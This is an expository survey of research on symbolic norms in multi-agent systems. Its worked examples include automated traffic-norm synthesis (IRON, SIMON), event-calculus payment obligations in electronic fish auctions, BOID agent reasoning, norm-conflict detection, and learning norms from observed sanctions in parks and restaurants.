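Designing a law in advance requires a description of the whole system, which may not exist if outsiders can add their own agents. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) presented IRON, a program that monitors a running system and adds norms when something goes wrong. IRON was tested on a simulated junction of two roads on a 19-by-19 grid. The cars follow random routes, moving one cell per time step, and each car perceives three cells, one to its left, one in front and one to its right. Three new cars enter at every time step, so collisions are frequent.

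IRON starts without any norms and repeats four steps:

1. **Detect.** A function that the programmer supplies picks out collisions.
2. **Create.** IRON retrieves what a car in the collision perceived one tick earlier and what it did. It then creates a norm against doing that in that situation.
3. **Evaluate.** Cars may obey or break the norm, and IRON records whether a collision follows.
4. **Generalise or discard.** IRON merges related norms that perform well into a broader one. It deactivates norms that perform badly, and splits a broad norm again if part of it fails.

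One norm this process produced is ⟨left(>), obl(stop)⟩, which means that a car must stop if another car on its left is heading towards its right. The norm applies whatever is in front of the car or to its right. Since a car can only go or stop, this obligation to stop is equivalent to a prohibition on going, whereas the two versions of the litter norm are not equivalent.

IRON scores each norm for effectiveness and necessity. If cars obeyed the norm safely *s* times and obeyed it but still collided *h* times, its latest effectiveness score is *s* / (*s* + 5*h*), so nine safe cases and one collision give 9/14, or about 0.64. If *v* violations led to a collision and *u* did not, its latest necessity score is 2*v* / (2*v* + *u*). IRON combines each of these with the norm's earlier scores in a running average. Cars must sometimes break a norm to provide evidence that it is necessary, and in the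 main experiment they broke norms 30% of the time.

The left-hand norm scored 0.86 for effectiveness and 0.90 for necessity. Another norm, which requires a car to stop behind another travelling in the same direction, scored 0.83 for effectiveness but only 0.33 for necessity. Breaking it rarely causes a collision, but cars have to follow it to avoid all collisions.

Each of the three cells in a norm can hold one of six values: four headings, "nothing", or a blank that matches anything. That allows 6³ = 216 norms and 2²¹⁶ (more than 10⁶⁵) possible sets of norms. In a typical run, IRON examined only 16 norms and 20 sets. The first collision came at tick 13, and by tick 3,349 IRON had settled on four norms that prevented collisions among cars that complied. All 100 runs reached a stable set, with average scores of 89.73% for effectiveness and 73.15% for necessity. Effectiveness is below 100%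 partly because IRON penalises every norm involved in a collision when it can't identify which one was responsible. IRON still reached a stable set in every run when cars broke half the norms that applied to them, but failed when cars broke more than 80%.

Morales and colleagues also compared IRON's norms with traffic lights. A trip that would take 19 ticks without stops took about 27 under the norms and 46 with the lights. But the lights let only one of the four incoming lanes move at a time, so they are a weak baseline.

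IRON generalises cautiously. If it has norms for giving way to ambulances and police cars, it won't create one for all emergency vehicles until it has also seen what happens with fire engines. *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) introduced a successor, SIMON, which generalises from ambulances and police cars alone and backtracks if the broader norm fails for fire engines. The paper took its goals of few, simple norms from Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000). Over 200 runs of each method, the best version of SIMON produced sets with about 42% fewer norms and 60% fewer conditions than IRON's, with similar effectiveness. It also arrived at the same set in 141 runs, whereas IRON produced 173 different sets. A smaller set can still be more restrictive, since the single norm "give way to every vehicle" restricts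 a driver more than separate norms for ambulances and police cars do.

### What the grid supplies

IRON generates its norms automatically, but people supply almost everything that goes into them. The programmer lists the actions, the three cells and the values that each cell can hold. SIMON also needs a hand-made classification in which a fire engine counts as an emergency vehicle. A car sees only part of the junction, but it always sees that part correctly. Harm is equally easy to identify, since two cars in the same cell have collided.

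A park is harder to model than a grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz remark that a law against leaving garbage in public places assumes that agents can identify garbage and public places. Even on roads, norms that prevent collisions can cause other harm. *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) gives the example of one norm to stop for cars on the left and another to stop for cars on the right, which together prevent collisions but create a deadlock. A program detects this problem only if someone has set it to count deadlocks as well as collisions.

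*On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, a 2015 journal article by Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, reports that IRON has also produced norms against inappropriate uploads in an online community, where users can complain about content. This extends the method beyond traffic, but a complaint, like a collision, is a ready-made signal of harm, and users have already made the difficult judgement about which content is inappropriate.

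More realistic descriptions also multiply the situations that norms have to cover. The count below starts from the cells in IRON's junction and adds features, including SIMON's five vehicle types (ambulance, police car, fire engine, car and bike).

| What a car perceives | Possible contents of a cell | Cells | Possible views |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heading, or nothing | 5 | 3 | 125 |
| A heading and one of five vehicle types, or nothing | 21 | 3 | 9,261 |
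| The same, in two more cells | 21 | 5 | 4,084,101 |
| The same, and whether it is raining | 21 | 5 | 8,168,202 |

These are the views of one car. Someone who designs a law in advance from the states of the whole system must also account for the positions of the other agents, which multiplies the number of states. Two robots on a 10-by-10 grid have 10,000 possible arrangements, including those where they share a cell, and five robots have 10 billion. This growth is one reason researchers have kept their test worlds small.

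Symbolic norms may still work in larger worlds, because one norm can cover many situations. "Stop for anything on your left that is heading right" covers 25 of the 125 views in the first row and 2,205 of the 9,261 in the second, without getting longer. But such a norm is safe only if the details it leaves out don't matter. A program must either discover this from experience, which gets harder as most views become rare, or rely on a person's classification.

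Using a language model to write norms doesn't necessarily remove the need for lists. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to create a norm for a simulated society, but the prompt still supplies the roles, scenes, objects, actions and observable events.

### Small worlds and proofs

Shoham and Tennenholtz's grid is an example of the "limited environments" for which Savarimuthu and colleagues criticise traditional methods. Shoham and Tennenholtz call the grid idealised, say that their aim was to prove results about social laws, and tell readers to treat the traffic laws mainly as a demonstration. To prove that robots never collide, researchers need a complete account of how the robots can move, and nobody has one for a building with visitors, closing doors and flat batteries. Engineers can sometimes make the real place resemble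 the model, for example by marking out lanes in a warehouse and admitting only approved robots.

This defence works less well for IRON, because IRON's success at the junction is a measured frequency, like a language model's accuracy on test stories. A later paper, *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017), looks for norms that rational agents are likely to adopt. This relaxes the assumption about obedience but doesn't change where the description of the world comes from.

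Recent research on guarantees still uses small grids. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that every move succeeds. Each agent plans as if it were alone, and a number called *α* measures the fraction of its expected reward that it is sure to keep when all the others do the same. In one example, two agents in opposite corners of a 2-by-2 grid want to swap places. Without a law, they may collide, and neither is guaranteed any reward. If a law allows only clockwise movement, both arrive and *α* is 1.

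The same kind of law gives *α* = 1 on longer grids, two cells wide, as long as moves never fail. When moves can fail, *α* drops below 1 in all the scenarios that Fernandez and colleagues tested. If slow moves always succeed, adding a ban on fast driving to the clockwise law brings *α* back to 1, but the extra travel time makes the ban worthwhile only on the smaller grids. Fernandez and colleagues call their test settings "toy environments" and leave the automatic design of such laws to future work.

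## An electronic auction: norms as rules that a program monitors

The traffic laws on a grid worked because every robot obeyed them. The operators of an auction that admits other people's software cannot assume obedience, since a buyer's program may win an item and then not pay for it. They therefore need norms that a program can monitor during trading.

### The fish market

Auction houses on the Mediterranean coast traditionally sell fresh fish by Dutch auction. The price of a lot falls by about four steps a second until a buyer bids or the price reaches a level at which the house withdraws the lot. The winner can choose to take only some of the boxes, and the house then auctions the rest in another round. Noriega's *Agent Mediated Auctions* (1997) used this market as a metaphor for auctions between software agents. In *Competitive Scenarios for Heterogeneous Trading Agents*, Rodríguez-Aguilar,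 Martín and colleagues turned it into a test in which programs of any design bid under the same market conditions.

This work led to electronic institutions, programs through which agents must deal with one another. These institutions set what agents are permitted and forbidden to do, and under what circumstances, according to *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005). In *MASFIT*, Cuni, Esteva and colleagues (2004) connected one such institution to the computers of real auction houses, so that a buyer's agent could take part in several auctions at once, on equal terms with the people in the hall.

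In MASFIT, outside agents can only take the role of buyer. The institution's own programs fill the staff roles, such as admitting buyers and announcing lots. Each activity is a "scene", a conversation with a fixed protocol, and a map of the scenes determines which ones an agent in a given role can enter next. A buyer's agent sends a price to a staff program, which bids once the falling price reaches that level. The agent itself never enters the auction room. In one run, three agents sent prices of 12, 12.5 and 10 euros for the same lot in Tarragona. The program with the 12.5 order would bid first, unless someone in the hall bid earlier.

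Designers draw the roles, scenes and map in an editor called ISLANDER, which also checks the specification for errors. A second program, AMELI, then runs the institution. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) stress that AMELI can run any institution specified in this way, not only auctions. A filter attached to each agent lets through only the messages that the protocol allows at that moment.

### Blocking a violation or punishing it

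The papers on AMELI call this filtering "enforcing" the rules. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot used a more specific term, regimentation, for making violations impossible. Enforcement in the narrower sense means leaving violations possible, but detecting them and applying sanctions.

Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, describe two ways to regiment a ban on certain bids. The auction software can block them, or transmit them but give them no effect. The second way relies on what philosophers and lawyers call institutional power. Raising a hand counts as a bid only if the person has the power to bid at that point, just as banging a table with a mallet closes a meeting only if the chairperson does it. Power differs from permission. An auction house might forbid its auctioneer to sell to relatives and still treat such a sale as binding.

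Obligations are usually harder to regiment than prohibitions, because a filter can stop a message but can't make an agent send one. AMELI can reject a bid made in the wrong scene, for example, but it can't make a buyer transfer money. The house could demand a deposit and deduct the price from it, but that would keep out buyers who can't tie up cash in advance. Artikis and colleagues say that societies of agents need sanctions because opportunities for effective regimentation are usually very limited.

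### "The winning bidder must pay before the deadline"

Artikis and colleagues write norms in the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and their effects that Robert Kowalski and Sergot published in 1986. It describes the world with fluents, properties whose values can change over time, such as whether a buyer owes money. Under the main axiom, a fluent has a value at a given time if an earlier event gave it that value and no event since has ended it. A similar axiom covers values that held from the start. Under another, giving a fluent a new value ends the old one. A value holds from just after the event that starts it up to and including the moment of the event that ends it.

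Artikis and colleagues applied this to the contract-net protocol, in which a manager invites bids for a task and awards it to one bidder. The successful bidder must report the result by a deadline. The payment norm can follow the same pattern. Below, *A* is the agent that declares a sale and *B* is the buyer, while `obl` stands for an obligation and `pow` for a power. `initiates` links an event to the value it gives a fluent, `holdsAt` gives a fluent's value at time *T*, and the arrow means "if":

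```
1. initiates(sell(A,B,Lot,Price), obl(B,pay(B,Lot,Price)) = true, T) ←
       holdsAt(pow(A,sell(A,B,Lot,Price)) = true, T)

2. initiates(pay(B,Lot,Price), obl(B,pay(B,Lot,Price)) = false, T) ←
       holdsAt(obl(B,pay(B,Lot,Price)) = true, T)

3. initiates(deadline(Lot), obl(B,pay(B,Lot,Price)) = false, T) ←
       holdsAt(obl(B,pay(B,Lot,Price)) = true, T)

4. initiates(deadline(Lot), sanctioned(B) = true, T) ←
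       holdsAt(obl(B,pay(B,Lot,Price)) = true, T)
```

Under rule 1, a sale creates an obligation to pay, provided that the agent declaring the sale has the power to sell. Under rule 2, payment ends the obligation. If the obligation still stands when the clock issues the deadline event, rule 3 ends it and rule 4 records a sanction.

Suppose that only the auctioneer, *a1*, has the power to sell, and that the program receives this log:

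| Time | Event | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b2* declares the hake sold to *b1* for 120 | nothing, since *b2* has no power to sell |
| 2 | *a1* declares the hake sold to *b1* for 120 | *b1* must pay 120, from time 3 |
| 3 | *a1* declares the squid sold to *b2* for 90 | *b2* must pay 90, from time 4 |
| 5 | *b2* pays 90 for the squid | *b2*'s obligation ends |
| 8 | deadline for the hake | *b1*'s obligation ends, and a sanction on *b1* holds from time 9 |
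| 9 | deadline for the squid | nothing, since *b2* no longer owes anything |

If *b1*'s owner asks why *b1* was sanctioned, the program can list every step behind the sanction. *b1* still had an obligation at the deadline, time 8. The obligation arose from the sale at time 2, which *a1* had the power to make, and no event between times 2 and 8 ended it. The owner can dispute any of these steps, for example by showing a receipt for a payment that is missing from the log. Anyone who runs the same rules on the same log gets the same verdict. This traceability is the main argument for symbolic norms, and it matters most where a verdict costs somebody money.

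The trace also shows choices that the programmer may have made without noticing. If *b1* pays at time 8, the program still records a sanction, because the obligation holds at the moment of the deadline. That is correct if the rule requires payment "before the deadline", but wrong if it requires payment "by the deadline". A payment of 119 euros has no effect. Because of rule 3, *b1* no longer owes the 120 euros after the deadline, which few auction houses would want. A house that wants the money plus a surcharge needs another rule for what *b1* must do after breaking the duty, the kind of rule that causes the difficulty in Chisholm's sentences.

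The sanction is also only a record, with no penalty attached, as in the contract-net example from Artikis and colleagues. They mention house rules under which bidders who bid out of turn lose the power to enter other auctions. A fifth rule could do the same to *b1*. The software would then punish a violation the house couldn't regiment by regimenting entry to other auctions, blocking *b1* from them.

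### Checking the rules before anyone trades

Artikis and colleagues also wrote their protocol in a second language, C+, which a program called the Causal Calculator translates into propositional logic for a satisfiability solver. With one manager, three bidders and at most two rounds of bidding, no run of the protocol can exceed 22 steps. They asked the solver to find a run of up to 22 steps in which a bidder must report on a task that nobody has awarded to it. The solver found none, so this cannot happen in a protocol of that size. They also proved by hand that it cannot happen with any number of bidders.

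Designers can check in this way that no agent is ever obliged to do something it is forbidden to do, or that violating an obligation always leads to a sanction. The four payment rules would fail the second check. They don't require the clock to issue a deadline event after each sale, so in some runs a buyer never pays and is never sanctioned.

Buyers have an interest in such checks too. *Enabling Automatic Certification of Online Auctions* (2014) proposes that auction houses publish their protocols in a machine-readable language, so that a visiting agent can verify them before it enters. For example, if a house claims that a certain bidding strategy is optimal, the agent could check the claim itself instead of trusting the house.

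The checks become slower as a protocol grows, and Artikis and colleagues had not systematically tested the Causal Calculator with very large numbers of agents. It was also too slow to follow events as they happened. Their event calculus program, written in Prolog, was fast enough to do this and scaled better with more participants or rounds. Urovi, Bromuri and colleagues, in *Initial Steps Towards Run-Time Support for Norm-Governed Systems*, also use an event calculus to compute which actions are possible and permitted at each moment and which sanctions are due.

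### How an agent decides whether to pay

The monitor needs only *b1*'s observable behaviour, regardless of how *b1* works internally. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes the internal design of an agent that has to choose between its obligations and what it wants. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of the four is a set of if-then rules, and the type of agent depends on which sets override which others.

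An agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues keep the six rankings that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires overrule its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. Within these six, a "social" agent ranks obligations above desires and a "selfish" one does the reverse. A "simple-minded" or stable agent ranks its earlier intentions above both.

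The program starts from the agent's observations and applies belief rules until no more apply. It then applies one rule from the next set in the ranking and returns to the belief rules to work out the consequences. A rule applies if its condition is among the conclusions so far and its own conclusion doesn't contradict them. When no rule can add anything, the program passes the conclusions to a planner.

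Suppose that *b1* has won the hake and has enough money either to pay for it or to buy a lot of squid. A programmer might give it these rules:

- **Beliefs:** if I buy the squid, I don't pay; if I pay, I don't buy the squid; if I don't pay, the house bars me; if the house is not to bar me, I pay.
- **Obligation:** if I have won, I pay.
- **Desires:** I buy the squid; the house doesn't bar me.

| Type of agent | First rule applied | Outcome |
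|---|---|---|
| Social | the obligation to pay | pays and gives up the squid |
| Selfish, wants the squid most | the desire for squid | buys the squid, doesn't pay, expects to be barred |
| Selfish, wants access most | the desire not to be barred | pays and gives up the squid |
| Social but stable, already intends to buy the squid | the intention to buy the squid | buys the squid, doesn't pay, expects to be barred |

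The third agent pays only because of the sanction. The fourth ranks its obligations above its desires but still violates the norm, because it ranks an earlier decision above both. Broersen and colleagues accept this consequence. Intentions are meant to make behaviour stable, and an agent of this type keeps to them unless something makes it reconsider.

The result depends heavily on how the programmer phrases the beliefs. The program can't reverse a rule, so it can't infer from the belief that non-payment leads to a ban that avoiding the ban requires payment. If we delete the last belief, the third agent first concludes that the house won't ban it, then buys the squid and doesn't pay. The belief about the ban no longer applies because it would contradict the agent's earlier conclusion. The agent's reasoning is then the wishful thinking that the ranking was meant to exclude.

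A fixed ranking also ignores amounts. If paying a bill would keep the selfish agent that most wants squid from getting it, the agent would skip a bill of one euro as readily as one of 120. Winikoff and colleagues' commuter, by contrast, chooses a plan according to which consequences it prefers. Broersen and colleagues mention attaching gains and losses to the rules, but leave this for later work.

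They do insist that the agent work out the full consequences of a choice before making it. In an example from Frank Dignum and others, Al owes one task to Bob and an incompatible one to Chris, and must tell Bob if he isn't going to do Bob's. Bob's task may be trivial while the damage from failing to warn him is large, so Al would choose badly if he compared only the two tasks. When the ranking leaves a choice open, the full version of BOID builds several complete sets of conclusions and selects one. The proposed selection methods include picking at random, and Broersen and colleagues concede that all of them have drawbacks. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) extended the architecture in *BOID* to make explicit why an agent adopts and ranks its goals.

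### When the norms themselves conflict

So far *b1* has had to weigh a norm against a desire. Now suppose its owner forbids it to make any payment above 100 euros. It then violates a norm whether or not it pays the 120 euros it owes.

*Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2008) describes a program that detects such conflicts automatically. In its notation, a norm consists of an obligation, permission or prohibition, the agent and role it applies to, an action, limits on the numbers in the action, and the times at which the norm was introduced, takes effect and expires. The program first checks whether the two norms can refer to the same agent, role and action. It then uses a constraint solver to check whether any values satisfy the limits of both. Here the action is paying for the hake, and the price of 120 is above 100, so the norms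 conflict.

To resolve a conflict, the program adds a limit to one of the norms so that they no longer overlap. It could exempt the hake from the owner's ban. The debt is for one exact sum, so limiting it would mean cancelling it. Vasconcelos and colleagues formalise two legal principles for choosing which norm to limit. Under *lex posterior* the later norm prevails, and under *lex superior* the norm from the higher authority does. For *b1*, *lex posterior* leaves a loophole, because the owner could wait until *b1* has won and then issue the ban. *Lex superior* closes the loophole if someone has specified that the house ranks above the owner.

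Vasconcelos and colleagues' definition of a conflict can also be too broad. In one example, an agent must deploy a sensor at a grid position with *X* between 10 and 50 and *Y* between 5 and 45, while a prohibition covers *X* from 5 to 60 and *Y* from 15 to 40. The two rectangles overlap, so the program reports a conflict. But if the obligation requires only one deployment somewhere in its rectangle, the agent can choose (20, 10) and comply with both. They acknowledge that obligations are normally read this way, but for simplicity they treat norms as covering every value in their range.

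Some conflicts can't be found from the norms alone. In a rescue scenario from Vasconcelos and colleagues, a military team must evacuate stranded aid workers, but it is forbidden to share intelligence from its drones or to fly its helicopters in bad weather. When the weather turns bad, its only option is to call on a second team, which needs the intelligence. A program can detect this conflict only if it has information about how these actions depend on one another. Vasconcelos and colleagues admit that such dependencies "can be hard to establish in real-life scenarios" and that somebody would have to elicit and formalise them.

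Later researchers have disagreed about when to resolve conflicts between norms and on what principle. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) presents a way to choose which norms to drop permanently before deployment, so that the agent doesn't use resources on resolving conflicts later. This approach suits a fixed rulebook better than instructions that keep changing. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) starts with the example of a woman who told her sibling weeks ago not to help her cook and now asks for help with the vegetables. It derives the field's common strategies for resolving conflicts within one defeasible logic.

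*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) proves that, under its own rules, a narrow prohibition makes an exception to a broader obligation whichever came first, but a narrow obligation makes an exception to a broader prohibition only if the obligation came later.

### Labelled events and hand-written rules

All of these programs start from events that already have names. In MASFIT this is easy to arrange, because staff register each lot, the auction house's computers report the prices and bids, and an agent can send only the types of message that the protocol contains. Fish auctions are real markets, so they count against the strong form of the claim about simplified environments, that symbolic norms can work only in toy worlds. However, people had made the auction simple long before anyone programmed it. They gave it few moves, a public price and an exact moment of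 sale because buyers and sellers also need to agree quickly on what has happened.

Other norms of the same market are much harder to encode. Buyers should not collude to keep prices down, but no agent sends a message of type "collude". Someone would have to define which bidding patterns count as collusion, and buyers would then look for patterns that the definition misses. Artikis and colleagues face the same difficulty in their own example, where a bidder may offer a task "related" to the one the manager asked for, and programmers have to define "related" for each application. Artikis and colleagues also let a bidder meet its obligation just by reporting a result. They say that in more realistic settings, others should be able to observe that the bidder has done the work.

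Encoding the rules also takes a lot of work. The four payment rules cover one sentence of an auction house's terms. Part payments, refunds and disputed lots would each need more rules, and a programmer would have to check how the new rules interact with the old ones. Researchers have since tried using language models to draft the rules as a program, which a solver then runs.

### How much the lack of a standard notation matters

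He and his colleagues add a third cause, the lack of a standard notation. They say it slows progress because researchers can't easily build on one another's advances. The notations they list include conditional rules, temporal logic, action languages such as the event calculus, and many that researchers devised for a single domain.

The auction example shows that these systems don't share a notation for norms. ISLANDER uses diagrams, Artikis and colleagues use two languages for one protocol, and BOID uses its own rules. The conflict detector of Vasconcelos and colleagues could not process the four payment rules without a translation. Its basic notation doesn't cover conditional norms such as "if you buy, you must pay", though they sketch an extension.

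Some of this variety has a good reason, since C+ suited checks before deployment and the event calculus suited live monitoring. But Artikis and colleagues reported a translation for only part of C+ and left open exactly how the two languages are related. Some tools have also been reused, as in *Institutional AI* (2026), a framework for governing present-day AI agents that builds on both ISLANDER and AMELI.

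The complaint therefore describes the field fairly, and it probably explains some duplicated effort. It explains less convincingly why the test worlds have stayed small, because even if everyone had adopted the event calculus in 1986, a programmer would still have to decide what counts as collusion at a fish auction.

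## The restaurant and the park: inferring norms from observed sanctions

Programmers give auction software its rules, but a newcomer's agent may not know them all. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, give the example of a casual user of an auction site. She doesn't know that the house forbids anyone who has won three items of one type in a row from bidding for a fourth. They propose that the agent watch whom others punish and work out why. In 2019, *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* reported that there was still little research on how people or agents infer norms, apart from a few simulations.

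Punishment helps distinguish norms from habits. Most visitors to a park may walk clockwise around a pond, but this is only a habit if nobody shouts at those who don't. Like the IRON program at the road junction, the agents in this section learn from bad events. IRON designed new norms for every car, whereas each of these agents tries to discover norms that others already enforce.

### Littering: what came before the scolding

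Each agent records what it sees as labelled facts, such as `happens(2, litter(A))`, which means that agent A littered at time 2. Some labels, such as yelling or shaking one's head, count as sanctions. When B sanctions A, an observer saves A's last few actions before the sanction. The number of actions it saves is the window size. From time to time, it searches the saved sequences for a norm:

1. It counts how many sequences contain each action, and drops actions that fall below a threshold.
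2. It combines the remaining actions into pairs and counts again, then does the same for longer combinations, up to the window size. Pairs can repeat an action, because others may tolerate littering once but punish it the second time.
3. Everything that reaches the threshold becomes a candidate norm.
4. The agent asks another agent nearby whether a candidate really is a norm.

The worked example in the 2013 paper has ten sequences of three actions, each ending in a sanction. Eating and littering appear in all ten, and moving in four. Eating directly followed by littering appears in all ten, and the reverse order in five. With a threshold of 50% of sequences, the candidates are eating, littering and both pairs. Raising the threshold to 100% removes littering followed by eating.

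No threshold can separate eating from littering in these data, because everyone who littered had also eaten. The algorithm uses only sequences that ended in a sanction, so it ignores visitors who ate, used the bin and left without being sanctioned. In the fourth step, the agent therefore has to ask whether eating is prohibited and, if not, whether littering is. It could have asked for a list of norms on arrival, but the list might be long, and a stranger might lie. Asking about specific candidates reduces the scope for lying but doesn't prevent it.

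Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues simulated a park with 100 agents: 50 that never littered, 46 that did, and four that punished littering. In a sample run where agents could check candidate norms only with a punisher, all of them had identified the norm against littering by iteration 91. When they could ask any agent that had already identified it, they all did so in seven iterations.

In another experiment, agents moved between several parks. On average, 77% of the agents in a park had identified its norm if they remembered norms from earlier visits, compared with 47% if they didn't. When litterers could use their knowledge of norms to choose where to live, they moved to a park without punishers about 100 iterations sooner than when they relied only on their past satisfaction with each park.

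An agent deletes a norm when it no longer observes sanctions that support it. This is reasonable if the punishers have left, but a mistake if everyone has started to comply. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility and note that the agent may then break the norm, be sanctioned and learn it again.

### Tipping: what was missing

Obligations are harder to infer. A waiter may yell at a customer for not tipping, but the record contains no event called "didn't tip". In 2010, the same four researchers dealt with this by comparing sequences that ended in a sanction with sequences that didn't. The six restaurant visits below are invented to illustrate their method.

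| Visit (invented data) | Customer's actions | Waiter's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | order, eat, pay, leave | scolds |
| 2 | order, eat, pay, tip, leave | none |
| 3 | order, pay, leave | scolds |
| 4 | order, eat, pay, tip, leave | none |
| 5 | order, pay, tip, leave | none |
| 6 | order, eat, pay, leave | none |

With a window size of three, the agent saves "eat, pay, leave" from visit 1 and "order, pay, leave" from visit 3. It sets the first threshold at 100%, so "pay", "leave" and "pay, leave" pass because they appear in both sequences. "Eat" and "order" each appear in only one of the two sequences (50%), so the agent discards them.

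The agent then examines the four visits without a scolding, in which the customer always pays and later leaves. It looks for longer unbroken sequences that include these actions, since the extra action may be what the scolded customers left out. "Pay, tip, leave" appears in visits 2, 4 and 5, or 75% of the four. With the second threshold at 80%, as in one experiment, the agent finds nothing, because the customer in visit 6 left without tipping and the waiter didn't scold them. If the agent lowers the threshold to 70%, "pay, tip, leave" becomes a candidate norm, meaning that customers must tip after paying.

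"Eat, pay", which would mean that customers must eat before they pay, also reaches 75%, through visits 2, 4 and 6. But the customer in visit 1 ate before paying and still got a scolding, so this can't be the whole explanation. The agent again has to ask someone to rule out the false candidate.

The 2010 simulation had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who didn't, and four waiters who punished some of the non-tippers. With a window size of one, tipping was the only candidate in 5% of 20 attempts, and the agent missed it in 30%. With a window size of five, it was the only candidate in 85%. Larger windows brought no further improvement because at most five events could precede a sanction in this simulation. In a real restaurant, a larger window would also include coincidental events such as dropped forks and phone calls. Lower thresholds also add false candidates. The agent generated nine candidates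 with both thresholds at 100% and 57 with both at 50%.

### Learning from people who comply

These methods only work if some agents break the norms. If everyone in a restaurant tips, the waiter never scolds anyone and the agent learns nothing. Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi had proposed inferring norms from what agents always do or always avoid instead, but that works badly when violations are common. Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015) combined the two kinds of evidence in a short paper. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account.

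Their agents move between the nodes of a graph, which represent states. Candidate norms say that an agent must reach a node or must never reach it, sometimes only after passing through another node. For each candidate, the observer keeps the odds that the norm exists, compared with there being no norms at all. It updates them after each observation:

new odds = old odds × P(observation, given the norm) / P(observation, given no norms)

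Suppose two equally good routes lead from a park gate to a fountain, one along a path and one through a flower bed. The candidate norm is "never enter the flower bed", with prior odds of 0.5. This number and those below follow the paper's main settings. Walkers comply with norms 99% of the time, other agents see 99% of violations, and they sanction 99% of the violations they see. At any step, there is also a 1% chance of a punishment unrelated to any norm. A walker crosses the flower bed, and someone scolds him.

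- **The scolding.** If the norm exists, the probability of a scolding in the flower bed is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. If there are no norms, it is 0.01. The ratio is about 98.
- **The route.** If the norm exists, only the 1% of walkers who disregard it might cross the flower bed, and half of them do, which gives a probability of 0.005. If there are no norms, the probability is 0.5. The ratio is 0.01.
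- **The result.** The new odds are 0.5 × 98 × 0.01, or about 0.49.

The odds have hardly changed. The scolding is strong evidence for the norm, but the crossing is almost equally strong evidence against it, because hardly anyone would have crossed if the norm existed. Under these settings, the observer learns more from walkers who take the path without incident. Each one nearly doubles the odds, since the probability of taking the path is 0.995 with the norm and 0.5 without it. If the observer instead expected violations 30% of the time, the scolded crossing would raise the odds from 0.5 to about 15. In the experiments, too, sanctions made a bigger difference when violations were more common.

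Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random graph with 35 nodes. Different norms can require the same behaviour, as "never enter the flower bed" and "take the path" do here, so they scored the learner's behaviour rather than the norms it listed. Precision is the share of the plans the learner carries out that comply with the real norms. Recall is the share of all compliant plans that the learner still considers permissible.

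| Method, after 20 observations | Rate of violations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 96% |
| Data mining | 1% | 45% | 5% |
| Bayesian | 30% | 67% | 85% |
| Data mining | 30% | 5% | 1% |

The Bayesian learner did far better, though about a third of its plans still broke a norm. Cranefield and colleagues say the older methods failed because they inferred many more norms than the Bayesian one and so ruled out too much. That explanation fits Oren and Meneguzzi's method but not data mining, which inferred an average of about 8 norms at the lower violation rate and 16 at the higher, compared with 18 for the Bayesian method. The test may also have favoured the Bayesian method, because the real norms were written in its own notation. Cranefield and colleagues mention this mismatch but consider the comparison valid because they scored behaviour.

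The Bayesian learner must also be given a walker's destination and possible routes in advance. This is realistic for bus passengers, whose routes and timetables are public, but less so for people strolling in a park. The candidate norms are limited to those that can be expressed in what Cranefield, in the abstract of a talk on the project, calls a "prespecified language".

### The sanction as a symbol

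All the methods that learn from sanctions assume that the agent can recognise them. The 2013 paper calls this a difficult problem and assumes that a separate module solves it, citing research on detecting emotions from avatars' faces, messages and emoticons. The Bayesian method represents every sanction by the same symbol. In 2024, Savarimuthu and colleagues wrote that their earlier work had assumed that a sanction arrives as "a signal (a symbol)". They added that the work had left open where sanctions come from, what types exist and why agents impose them.

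Suppose a robot in the park sees a man drop a cup. A woman calls out "Oh, brilliant!" and he laughs. She may be scolding him, teasing a friend or reacting to a goal on her phone. The robot has to pick out her words and work out whom she is addressing. Taken literally, the words are praise, so it also needs her tone and expression, and some idea of how friends in this place talk to each other. What the man does next may help, since someone who has been told off might pick up the cup or apologise. If the robot decides that she was scolding him, it still has to work out that she was objecting to the dropped cup and not to something he did five minutes earlier.

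The robot could most easily tell that she is scolding him if it already knew that people shouldn't drop cups, but that is what it is trying to learn. As Cranefield and colleagues point out, people can recognise an angry shout without hearing the words, or a police officer issuing a notice without knowing the offence. A robot could start from such clear cases. But many sanctions are less visible, such as a cold look or not being invited back. The 2013 paper says that its method can't handle a loss of reputation that nobody can observe, and that it may miss the cause of a speeding ticket that arrives two days later.

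The Bayesian method can tolerate some mistakes. Suppose the robot wrongly detects a scolding at one harmless step in five. A detected scolding in the flower bed then multiplies the odds of the norm by about 5 instead of 98, before taking the route into account, so the robot needs more observations. But more observations help only if the mistakes are random. If the robot mistakes loud laughter for shouting, and people laugh mostly at the picnic tables, further observations will make it more confident that picnics are forbidden.

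Ordinary events raise the same grounding problem, because someone has already decided what the label `litter(A)` covers. If visitors tolerate apple cores under the hedge but the record labels them as litter, the agent can't discover the exception. The collisions in IRON and the bids in the auction software were also identified in advance. A more expressive logic wouldn't help, because the agent would still reason from the same labels.

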